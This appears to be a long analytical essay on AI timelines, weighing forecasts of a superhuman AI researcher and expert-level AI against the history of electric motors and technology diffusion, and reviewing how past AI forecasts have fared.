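| Extend the rise in how much each point on the Epoch index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
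| Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming an explosion from software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Simulated futures in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

All of them concluded that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Those dates could be too late, because most of the trend methods leave out further acceleration from automation. If the simulated futures must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the date moves later than February, because growth since May then looks less dramatic.

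The agreement among the dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods rely on figures from Anthropic. Two of them use staff reports of a kind METR distrusts. If Anthropic's figures are too high, most of the dates are too early.

Lifland and colleagues also admit that this was unlikely under their model. They had last updated it less than three months before, and even its most aggressive version, by Daniel Kokotajlo, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be progressing at least 1.7 times as fast by November. The February date therefore comes from simulations that had been outliers in the model. A surprise of this size suggests that either METR's measurement or the model is wrong. Filtering the simulations fixes neither problem, since the remaining ones use the same equations. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

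The model's history suggests one possible source. *AI Futures Model*, which AI Futures Project released in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the change came from expecting AI to speed up research less before it could do the whole job. METR's report is evidence against that assumption. In August 2026, AI Futures Project wrote that its timelines had become only slightly shorter and that it was somewhat more confident in them.

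In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the change is in the right direction but that some people have overreacted. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 a little under 50%, and says he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. "Naively" is an important qualifier because simple extrapolation leaves out every bottleneck.

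The difference between early 2027 and mid-2028 matters a great deal to someone planning a response, but much less for a forecast of a SAR by the end of 2029, because even the latest date in the table is about eighteen months before then.

All of these dates depend on nobody deliberately slowing AI development by much, which is far from certain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump have not. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Lifland and colleagues also want a pause, which would delay the dates they forecast.

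### From AI research to every other field

A 35–65% chance of a TED-AI before 2028 implies that it would follow a SAR very quickly. If, for example, a SAR had a 75% chance of arriving in 2027 and a TED-AI had a 50% chance, then a TED-AI would also arrive that year in two-thirds of the cases where a SAR did.

Tadepalli objects that METR's report doesn't support this part of the forecast. METR studied how AI affects AI research at one company. People who expect a long wait for a TED-AI mostly attribute it to other causes, such as the difficulty of collecting data in other fields, and METR's findings don't address those causes. The report should therefore lead them to expect a SAR sooner, but not to change their estimate of the gap between a SAR and a TED-AI. Tadepalli is right, although if the gap stays the same, an earlier SAR also means an earlier TED-AI.

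The gap could be long because much of what experts know isn't written down, and feedback in many fields is slower than in AI research. Chan and colleagues also cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress. AI companies have worked around this in mathematics and coding by using problems whose answers software can check, but there is no automatic check for whether a lawyer handled a nervous witness well.

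Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help with AI research, from *broad* ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop requires only narrow capabilities. In principle, AI could become extremely good at improving its own training and solving mathematical problems while improving slowly at medicine or management. They consider this uneven acceleration more likely in the near future than a general one.

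Mowshowitz replies that a company with a SAR would use it to build better AI, and so would soon have a TED-AI. This assumes that better AI research is enough to produce one, which is the point in dispute. Cunningham and colleagues describe how it might be enough: a narrow system trying only to raise its benchmark scores might discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning as it works. It could then learn medicine or law from the limited data that people already have. Learning from so few examples must be possible in some form, because surgeons become experts after hundreds or thousands of operations, not millions. But no one knows whether a SAR would find the method in three months or ten years.

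This uncertainty affects a forecast for 2027 much more than one for 2029. If a SAR arrives at the end of 2027, a TED-AI could take two years to follow and still arrive by the end of 2029. Two years would be enough for a search that takes place mostly on computers, but probably not if the AI had to gather new data from hospitals, laboratories and courtrooms.

Erdil expects a much longer wait, partly because of *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that tasks people find easy can be very hard for machines. Animals have been evolving to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, but humans have had hardly any time to evolve to be good at arithmetic. Computers are therefore billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and, when he wrote, less than ten times faster at longer tasks such as researching a report. He expected their advantage to keep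 shrinking as they took on more of what humans do well. If so, the estimate of 20 million AI researchers may be much too high, because an AI that could do the whole job might need far more computing power than today's models use.

He also used spending on AI to estimate when all remote work would be automated. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs they could do from home. He multiplied this by four to cover the world, giving about $30 trillion, then lowered it to $20 trillion because poorer countries have fewer such jobs. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. He expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, so his median estimate was about 20 years, with a 30% chance of full automation within ten.

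AI revenue has so far grown faster since he wrote, which is evidence against the slowdown he expected. His calculation also measures how much work customers pay AI to do, so it is better evidence about how AI will change society than about what AI will be able to do by 2029.

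## How fast society absorbs a new technology

If a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) arrived at the end of 2027, society would have two years to reorganise around it before the end of 2029. American factories took about fifty years to reorganise around the electric motor. Factory owners knew about the motor from the start and could see that it worked, so the delay had other causes. Some of those causes may also slow the spread of AI.

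### Electric motors in the factory

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes factories before electricity. A single steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and if a shaft broke, a whole room stopped work.

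Electric motors probably first drove factory machines in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. By 1889, American manufacturers had electric motors totaling a little over 15,000 horsepower, about 0.25% of the power that drove their machinery. Ten years later the share was still below 5%, according to the economic historian Paul David (1990).

At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. One motor in the basement of a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms. This let the mill use power from a dam upriver, but nobody on the factory floor had to work differently. Many large plants kept their steam engines because big ones were still cheaper to run than motors.

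Engineers then tried dividing the machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor, so that one group could stop while the others ran. Finally they gave every machine its own motor, an arrangement called *unit drive*. According to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), this mattered so much because a factory without heavy shafts overhead could have lighter walls and a single storey. Managers could also place the machines in the order that materials passed through them, and change one department without shutting down the rest.

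Electricity supplied just over half of the power in American manufacturing in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year. In the 1920s it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

### Why the owners waited

David's main explanation, as quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, is that replacing factories that still worked was unprofitable. In a hypothetical example, a new electric factory costs $400,000 and saves $20,000 a year. An owner with a sound steam-powered factory would need 20 years to recover the money. But if the old factory has worn out and another like it would cost $350,000, the electric one costs only $50,000 more, which the owner would recover in two and a half years. So even an owner who admired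 the new design might sensibly wait decades for the old factory to wear out.

Other causes had little to do with motors. Electricity became much cheaper only after 1914–1917, when big regional power stations replaced small generators inside factories. That depended partly on politics, because the power companies first had to escape regulation by individual towns. The First World War and later laws ended mass immigration from Europe, which had brought in more than a million people a year. In the 1920s, industrial wages were 50–70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, and investment was plentiful. David and Wright think the surge in productivity came from all these causes together.

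Some of these obstacles are smaller for AI. A law firm can try an AI system for a monthly fee without rebuilding its office. But like an old factory, the firm's trained staff, software and hourly billing still work, and replacing them all at once would be expensive.

Steam power took even longer to spread than electricity. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, to pump water out of mines. Jason Crawford of Roots of Progress (2024) says it took more than fifty years for such engines to be widely used in factories, and about a hundred for ships and locomotives. Early engines were heavy and burned a lot of coal. They also produced an up-and-down motion instead of a rotating one, so the best way to run a factory with one was to pump water back up to a water wheel.

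Most of the delay in adopting steam came from bad engines, so it is a poor guide to how long society would take to absorb a TED-AI, which would work well from the day it arrived. Adding the whole steam delay to a forecast for a TED-AI double-counts the time it takes to improve the technology. The motor is a better precedent, though early motors had to improve as well.

Crawford's history also suggests that a technology's early effects can be a poor guide to its later ones. Railways at first increased the number of horses, because people and goods still had to get from the station to the farm. AI could likewise increase demand for some kinds of human work for years before replacing them. Crawford guesses that the AI transition will take decades.

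### Measuring the delay across countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies, including steamships, telephones, electricity and the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. It found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention.

Records rarely show when a country first used a technology, so researchers inferred the date from how its use grew later. In their model, use grows steeply soon after adoption and more gradually later. If use in a country is still rising steeply, the country probably adopted the technology recently.

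*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008), the working paper behind the article, puts the average adoption delay at 47 years. It found that the delay fell by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. The fall was about as steep before 1950 as after, so computers can't explain it.

Economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization have since extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) found an average delay of 41 years, though it varied greatly between technologies.

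| Technology | Invention | Average delay (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Steamships and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 78 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

It is tempting to extend the trend to AI. In the 2008 data, the average date of invention is about 1897 and the average delay is 47 years, so a straight line through the averages is:

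delay = 47 − 0.43 × (year of invention − 1897)

On this trend, the adoption lag reaches zero for technologies invented in about 2006. For ChatGPT, released in 2022, the lag would be minus seven years, which is impossible because the typical country would have adopted it in 2015. Comin and Hobijn themselves say the trend can't continue indefinitely.

Fink and colleagues avoid negative delays by assuming that the delay shrinks by a fixed percentage for each later year of invention. For all countries together, their estimate is:

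ln(delay) = 4.35 − 0.0111 × (year of invention − 1820)

For a technology invented in 2022, this gives about eight years. They also fitted the trend to smaller data sets and got quite different answers.

| Trend extended to an invention of 2022 | Delay (years) | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Comin and Hobijn, straight line | −7 | 2015 |
| Fink and colleagues, all countries | 8 | 2030 |
| Fink and colleagues, advanced economies only | 10 | 2032 |
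| Fink and colleagues, inventions since 1990 | 1.6 | 2024 |

Advanced economies have nearly always adopted new technologies first, so they should not need ten years to adopt something the whole world adopts in eight. The figure of 1.6 years is based on only three inventions, all generations of mobile network, and the data count everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. Solar power and electric cars, which require people to build and replace a lot of equipment, took decades despite being fairly recent.

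The starting date is just as uncertain. If AI began at the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, the formula for all countries puts worldwide adoption 17 years later, in 1973.

An even bigger problem is that these delays end when a country begins to use a technology in earnest, long before it has changed how most people work. The 2008 estimates imply that the United States adopted electricity in about 1902, but steam still provided around 80% of the power for factory machinery at the turn of the century, and the redesigned factory became common only in the 1920s. The falling delays are good evidence that AI will reach most countries quickly, but much weaker evidence that institutions will then reorganise quickly.

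### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a general account of AI on this history. They separate invention, the products people build on it, and the spread of those products. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the process into four stages: methods, products, early adoption and adaptation.

In software, the first stage is that language models get better at writing code. In the second, companies build coding tools around the models, because few people can do much with a model alone. In the third, programmers learn to work with the tools, often after some bad experiments. In the fourth, the industry changes. For example, every team might have software made just for it, and many software companies might disappear.

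Narayanan restated the argument in a conference speech, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). He said that adaptation takes decades and had hardly begun even in software, where people adopted AI early. He compared AI agents sold as "drop-in replacements" for workers to the electric motors that factory owners substituted for steam engines. By his count, factories took 40 years to find an arrangement that suited electricity.

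Although Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, they expect it to matter as much as the industrial revolution did, and their argument doesn't require AI progress to be slow. In a guide to their thesis, AI as Normal Technology, they found it strange that some readers came round to their view because GPT-5 had disappointed them. Whether a model is weak or brilliant doesn't show how long the later stages will take, so most of the evidence for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 doesn't affect their argument about society.

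Their view has an important exception. In the speech, Narayanan said that it holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that keeps building better AI. People who forecast a singularity by 2029 expect that discontinuity, so the example of the electric motor alone can't refute them. Narayanan also said that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, which suggests that he would expect a delay even after a SAR.

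It is less clear what he would expect of a TED-AI. According to a rebuttal, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the original essay's account of how people and AI would divide work doesn't apply to superintelligent AI. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the idea of superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent. But even a TED-AI that isn't godlike would weaken the comparison with electricity. Motors couldn't redesign a factory, so people had to work out the new layout by trial and error. A TED-AI would be better than the best management consultants at that kind of problem.

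### Ways that AI could spread faster

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that companies were slow to adopt computers partly because they had to hire an IT department, buy specialist software and keep it all secure. He suggests that an AI that could do most office jobs could do that work itself. It could start connecting itself to a company's systems the day after the company signed a contract, and it could plan the staff training.

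This would save a lot of time where the obstacle is a lack of expertise, but less where the company already knows what to do and has a reason to wait. The factory owner with a sound steam engine wasn't held back by a lack of engineering skill. A hospital with an excellent plan for reorganising its wards might still have to negotiate with the nurses' union, finish its current software contract and find out who is liable for mistakes.

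New firms could avoid some of this, because they have no old factory to write off. An accounting firm that starts in 2027 with six people and a thousand AI agents has no partners whose jobs depend on the old way of working. If it charges a tenth of the usual price, older firms must adapt or lose their clients. Competition could therefore transform an industry even if no established firm reorganised well.

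Replacing old firms still takes time, though. Suppose, for illustration, that firms built around AI have 1% of a market at the end of 2026 and double their share every year. They would have 8% at the end of 2029 and wouldn't reach half until the middle of 2032. Doubling every six months would take them past half by the end of 2029, but few industries let customers switch that easily. Schools, courts and hospitals, which are very important to social transformation, rarely face new competitors.

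Governments can move faster when they feel threatened. In early 1942 the United States halted civilian car production, and its carmakers switched to making tanks, trucks and aircraft. A government that feared a rival's AI might push its army, weapons factories and government offices to adopt AI similarly fast. But the carmakers already knew how to build engines and run assembly lines, and Americans accepted the disruption because they were at war.

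Crises can also loosen habits across a whole society. An essay from the R Street Institute gives the example of the Black Death, which killed 30–50% of England's population and allowed the surviving workers to demand higher wages. Parliament tried to freeze wages and tie people to their jobs in 1351, but failed. The essay's other clear example of deep change within one lifetime is the period from 1865 to 1945, when a poor farmer's son could be born among mules and open fires and live to see aeroplanes and atomic bombs. These are among the fastest deep transformations on record, and the second took 80 years.

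Governments can also slow AI down. Alexander considers regulation a very strong reason to expect a long delay, and it accounts for nearly all of the probability he gives to a delay of more than ten years. But he doesn't think it will always be decisive. Many office jobs need no official approval, and success in those could persuade regulators to allow AI elsewhere. Even the driverless-taxi company Waymo has lost only about five years to regulators, although a delay that long, starting now, would last beyond the end of 2029.

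### How far adoption has got

AI has reached people quickly. In October 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, Sam Altman said that 800 million people, about a tenth of the world's population, were using it every week. But someone who asks it one question in a week counts as a weekly user, so the figure is weak evidence of how much work AI does.

Institutions have moved more slowly than the people in them. The R Street Institute cites one study in which 84% of teachers had used AI tools, and another in which only 18% of American school districts offered formal guidance on AI in the 2023–24 school year. In Narayanan's terms, the teachers had reached early adoption, but most districts had not written the rules that adaptation would require.

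Surveys of firms can exaggerate adoption too. The same essay reports that 70% of businesses invest in collaboration tools that use AI. A company can fit that description just by paying for software that summarises its meetings, without changing who attends or what gets decided.

Revenue is better evidence, because customers don't usually keep paying for something useless. Alexander notes that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than personal computer companies' did at the same stage, and Todd's figures show the growth speeding up into early 2026. If, for illustration, AI companies together now earn $150 billion a year and that triples annually, they would earn about $4 trillion a year by the end of 2029, a fifth of Erdil's $20 trillion estimate of the world's pay for remote work. Because AI usually costs less than the people it replaces, it might by then be doing well over a fifth of that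 work. This revenue growth is the strongest evidence that AI could spread unusually fast, although few industries have tripled their revenue three years in a row from such a large base.

The effects on output look much smaller. David wrote that an observer in 1900 could have seen electric dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and AI seems to be at a similar point. A 2024 Thomson Reuters report found that legal and financial professionals expected AI to save them up to 200 hours a year, about a tenth of a full-time job. METR's survey suggested that faster work isn't always more valuable, and world economic growth hasn't visibly sped up so far.

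Evidence about AI's effect on jobs is hard to interpret. The R Street Institute found little sign that AI was eliminating work, and noted that unemployment was still low by historical standards. But overall unemployment could stay low while young people found it much harder to start a career, since AI tools for lawyers, designers and programmers do work that firms used to give to junior staff. Firms can also stop hiring long before they lay anyone off.

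User and revenue figures suggest a fast spread, while figures for institutions and output suggest delay. These findings may not conflict, because they measure different stages of adoption. Electric motors also sold well for decades before factories changed their layouts to suit them.

### The diffusion gap

Alexander defines the *diffusion gap* as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap will last less than three years and a 50% chance that it will last less than ten.

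His ten-year median starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. He halves that because AI has so far spread faster than the PC in nearly every way. The adjustment is rough, as he more or less admits. It depends on early adoption being a good guide to the slower stages that follow, and the history of electricity suggests that it might not be.

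However, AI will probably keep improving while society adopts it. Alexander expects AI that can do most knowledge work to be followed by AI smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, with a median of four years between the two. In most of his scenarios, therefore, the more powerful AI arrives while companies are still learning to use the weaker one. Unlike the PC, it might then be able to help with its own adoption.

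His estimates put little probability before the end of 2029. As a rough calculation, spreading his 25% evenly over the first three years gives about 8 percentage points per year.

| AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by | Time left before 2030 | Chance that it does half of them in that time |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 3 years | 25% |
| End of 2027 | 2 years | 17% |
| End of 2028 | 1 year | 8% |

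The even spread probably overstates the chance of the shorter periods, since even an eager company needs time to change its contracts and systems. Readers who think electricity is a good precedent would lower all three figures, while those who expect an intelligence explosion would raise them.

AI doing half of all knowledge work by 2029 would not amount to social transformation. Nurses, builders, cooks and drivers do most of their work with their hands, and schools, courts and parliaments could still run much as they do today. On Alexander's numbers, the chance of social transformation by the end of 2029 should therefore be well below 17%, even if AI that can do most knowledge work arrives at the end of 2027.

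## What forecasters say, and how well they have done

In a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander also gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. Other forecasters expect superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) as early as next year, while some surveys put the automation of all human work in the next century. Much of this gap exists because people are forecasting different milestones.

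### Forecasts as of November 2026

Several of the shortest forecasts appeared in the weeks after METR's report on Anthropic. In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Paul Christiano estimated about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

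Eleven days later, Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They disagree mainly about whether better software can keep speeding up research if the supply of chips is fixed. Erdil's dates have moved closer. In 2025 he expected the automation of remote work to take about 20 years, and his median for full automation is now 2040.

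The host, Dwarkesh Patel, has also changed his mind. For a year and a half, he argued that AI models' inability to learn on the job made them much less useful. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030. He defines superintelligence as AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, as quoted in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*.

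Larger groups mostly expect a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, who have excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars. The table shows the panel's latest dates, from the institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), along with forecasts from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, and AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, as Sarma and colleagues report it.

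| Milestone | Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Definition and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Probably in 2027 | A company would rather lose its human researchers than the AI; no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| SAR | Mowshowitz | November 2026 | A little under 50% in 2027 | AI that can fully automate AI research |
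| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | Could automate all white-collar work; no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| TED-AI or beyond | Christiano | November 2026 | About 33% within a year | Much better than humans at almost everything; development doesn't slow |
| TED-AI or beyond | Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Over 50% before 2029 | More competent than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion; no substantial slowdown |
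| TED-AI or beyond | Erdil | November 2026 | About 20% before 2029 | More competent than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion |
| TED-AI or beyond | Patel | November 2026 | By 2030 | At least as good as the best experts in every field |
| Human-level AI | Alexander | 2026 | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 | Able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs |
| Human-level AI | Metaculus | July 2026 | August 2028 (weaker version), October 2032 (stronger) | One system passes a fixed set of tests, including robotics for the stronger version |
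| Human-level AI | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | 80% before 2100; median of 2050 if it arrives by then | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Human-level AI | AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Median of 2047 | Machines outperform humans at every task |
| Automation of all work | Erdil | November 2026 | Median of 2040 | Full automation |
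| Automation of all work | AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Median of 2116 | Machines could do every occupation |

None of these forecasts is about social transformation, and few use the end of 2029 as their deadline. A straight line between Alexander's figures for 2027 and 2034 gives about a 32% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2029. The panel's experts are much more cautious. They give it an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and even odds of arriving by 2050 if it comes at all, which works out to about a 40% chance by 2050.

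The short forecasts aren't independent. Christiano was reacting to METR's report, and so were Lifland and colleagues. Alexander writes that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, whose 2025 scenario he helped write. Mother Jones describes the AI safety community as a small world and notes that Christiano is married to METR's Ajeya Cotra. When forecasters have read the same report and argued with each other about it, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if they had reached the same date separately.

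The AI Impacts survey has the opposite weakness. It covers thousands of researchers, but many of them may not have thought much about the question. Their median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for machines able to do every occupation. This 69-year gap is hard to explain, since a machine that is better at every task should already be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date partly to the time needed for deployment, but respondents were instructed to consider what was feasible, not what employers would adopt. Sarma and colleagues also report that rewording the same question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. The median for every task also moved 13 years earlier in a single year, from 2060 to 2047.

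### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also considers three scenarios for 2030. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform much. In the rapid-progress scenario, it writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The moderate-progress scenario falls between these two.

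The institute asks panellists to predict what percentage of the panel will say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matches reality. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. That leaves 49% for moderate progress.

The institute's original announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), presented these shares as the chances of each scenario. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), objected that panellists had predicted a vote, and the institute changed its wording.

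The survey result of 23% fits any chance from 0 to 46% that at least half the panel will choose rapid progress. If every expert were certain that exactly 23 of every 100 panellists would choose it in 2030, all of them would answer 23%, even though they saw no chance of half the panel choosing it. They would also answer 23% if they saw a 46% chance that half the panel would choose it and a 54% chance that nobody would, because half of 46 is 23.

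Another criticism in the forum post is that even the slow scenario is very ambitious. Someone who expects AI to stall completely still has to choose it, because it is the closest match. The 28% therefore includes outcomes with much slower progress than the institute described.

Still, the result shows that AI experts take the rapid scenario seriously. That scenario resembles a TED-AI, although its deadline is the end of 2030 rather than the end of 2029. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, find that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what AI company leaders say about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

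### Why sceptics and worried experts disagreed

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out whether people who disagree about the dangers of AI could persuade each other. The participants were 22 superforecasters and domain experts, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). They spent eight weeks discussing the risk and looking for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds.

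Neither group changed its mind much. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The two groups expected the answer to one of the best questions they found, among those that would be settled by 2030, to narrow this gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point.

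The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. So most of the sceptics' confidence about this century seems to have come from expecting change to be slow.

### Predictions that came too soon

In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1958 he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

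Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. He also said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is still about four years away.

These failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but they can't show that optimists are usually wrong by more than pessimists. A prediction that is too late can't be proved wrong until the event happens. Since human-level AI hasn't arrived, every failed prediction of its date must have been too early, and this would be true even if most forecasters were far too cautious. Davidson's base rate also already accounts for the years that passed without the AI that Simon, Good and Vinge predicted, so a forecaster who starts from it shouldn't lower the estimate for those years again.

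Predictions about smaller steps are a fairer test, because both kinds of mistake can show up. In March 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later said this had happened at Anthropic, and that people had read too much into the prediction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, still thinks the prediction was clearly wrong, because it had not come true across the industry.

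### Predictions that came too late

Most other recent forecasts have underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people how well AI would do on three benchmarks by June 2025. Domain experts gave probabilities of only 21%, 25% and 44% to the results that AI achieved, and superforecasters underestimated progress even more. The institute also found that in early 2025 AI had crossed one threshold relevant to biological weapons, which most experts in a survey hadn't expected until 2030.

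Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, checked forecasts over the last 18 months against what had happened by October 2026 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The forecasts came from superforecasters, AI experts, the public and Todd himself, and many were made for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
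|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time (METR) | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
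| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were already more optimistic than most. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that experts underestimated it less. Only AI company leaders tended to be too optimistic, and not by much. If an executive promised a result in six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have done well.

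Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. A score that doubles each year gains two points when it rises from 2% to 4%, but ten points when it rises from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who saw the first rise and expected two more points every year would guess far too low.

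AI's progress in mathematics surprised most forecasters. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked over 1,000 researchers when AI would solve an important unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems, though mathematicians have not formally validated it and may need several years to do so. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted such a result in July 2025, and Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

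Todd's comparison rests on only a handful of questions, and they overlap, because a better model raises scores in mathematics, programming and METR's tasks. Just five of his own forecasts were formal enough to score, and three of those fell within the range he gave. He judged the executives more loosely, since they rarely state probabilities or say exactly what would count as success. A rule that turns a forecast of six months into anything from six to 18 months is also hard to prove wrong.

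Benchmark questions also favour optimistic forecasters, because progress on real research tasks has been slower, as Naam found. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on economic growth or employment by now. So superforecasters' record is a reason to move forecasts for a SAR or a TED-AI earlier, but a much weaker reason to move forecasts for social transformation earlier.

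Forecasts of human-level AI have moved earlier too. In 2020 Cotra estimated how much computing power it would need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when companies could afford that much. Her forecast centred on the 2050s, but by 2022 she had moved it to 2040. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander says most of her assumptions held up well but her original date no longer seems plausible. Nobody can score the original forecast yet, and anyone who calls it a failure is relying on newer forecasts that could also be wrong.

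### A forecast of faster AI research

The pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (METR, 2025) bears directly on the intelligence explosion. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which published it in August 2025, asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters whether progress would become three times as fast before 2029.

The study measured progress in *effective compute*, which combines computing power with better methods. If a company uses twice as much computing power, and its methods need only half as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown fourfold. Experts and superforecasters estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

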